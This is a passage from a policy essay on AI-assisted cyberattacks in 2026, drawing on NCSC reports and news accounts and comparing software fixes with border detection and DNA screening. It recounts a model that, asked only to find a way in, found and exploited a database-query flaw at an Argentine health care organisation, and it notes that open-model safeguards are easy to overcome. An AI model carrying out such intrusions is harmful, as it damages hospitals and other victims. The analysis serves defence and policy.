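The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, provides broader evidence, reporting a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used software that security testers had developed for authorised practice attacks. The software directs an AI model through an intrusion and works faster and more thoroughly than a person. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

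Attackers reportedly used one such program, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

An attack on a health care organisation in Argentina shows how little skill an attacker may need. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, cites an account by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw in how a system handled database queries. The precedent of the fuzzer doesn't apply here, because a fuzzer finds a fault but leaves a person to turn it into an attack.

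The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in the attacks it examined, and said that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. This is good evidence that downstream defence can work against current attackers. It is also evidence that many organisations had not followed good security practice. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment.

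The November report seems to conflict with earlier ones, but both accounts can be right. In September and again in early November, Martin reported that experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Attackers were mostly using old flaws, so the number of attackers could grow without any rise in attacks on the new ones. Victims' reports may also have taken weeks to reach the agency.

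These attacks provide limited support for restricting access to AI models. Restricting the newest models would not have stopped the attackers, who were using older open ones with safeguards that Loui describes as easy to overcome. But developers had chosen to publish those older models, and delaying their release might have given victims longer to prepare. The victims probably would not have used the extra time, since many of the weaknesses had been known for years.

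Johnson reports that American policymakers were concerned about outages that seemed to result partly from widespread installation of fixes for flaws found by AI. Chismon had described this danger two months earlier, so installing every fix at once is not always the safest course.

Attackers may soon rely less on old weaknesses. On 1 December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. For the hospitals in the example above, even the four-month schedule would be far too slow once attackers had such models.

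### Comparison with border detection

Downstream defence, like border detection, begins after the dangerous material or capability is loose, but the two differ in how much a single success achieves.

| | Border detector | DNA screening | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders have to find | Each hidden shipment | Each dangerous order | The flaw, once |
| Who has to act | Officers at every crossing | Every company that makes DNA | Every owner of the software |
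| How an attacker gets round it | An unwatched route | A supplier that does not screen | An unfixed computer or another flaw |
| Possible cost of one failure | A destroyed city | An epidemic | Usually damage to one organisation, but sometimes to a whole power grid |

A border detector with a 30 per cent chance of catching any one shipment misses seven out of ten on average, and officers have to search just as hard for each one. By contrast, a complete software fix protects the computers that have it against every attacker who would use that flaw, however many there are. Nobody has to identify the attackers or know which AI model they used.

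That advantage applies to one flaw at a time. When one flaw is fixed, an attacker can look for another, and AI makes the search easier. Defenders make progress only if they remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones and attackers find them. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it dangerous. That outcome is more hopeful for organisations that can afford to rebuild than for a school that can't.

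DNA screening is closer to border detection, because every company has to recognise every dangerous order and a plotter can look for the weakest supplier. But a company has an easier job than a customs officer, because its customer has to state the exact sequence, while a smuggler hides the uranium behind shielding and lies about the cargo.

Monitoring a computer network is even more like catching nuclear material in transit, since defenders watch mostly innocent traffic for signs of an intruder. The NCSC finds that the new attack software is currently noisy and easy to detect, because it tries so many things so quickly. Unlike the weak radiation from highly enriched uranium, which is a property of the metal, this noise is something programmers can change, and the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. Johnson adds that hackers increasingly write new software for each attack,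 which makes them harder to recognise from their tools.

A model that has spread can also help defenders, unlike stolen uranium, which is no help to the officers searching for it. The people who protect hospitals and write software can use the same model as the criminals to find security flaws in their own systems, though this only helps if they have the staff to fix them.
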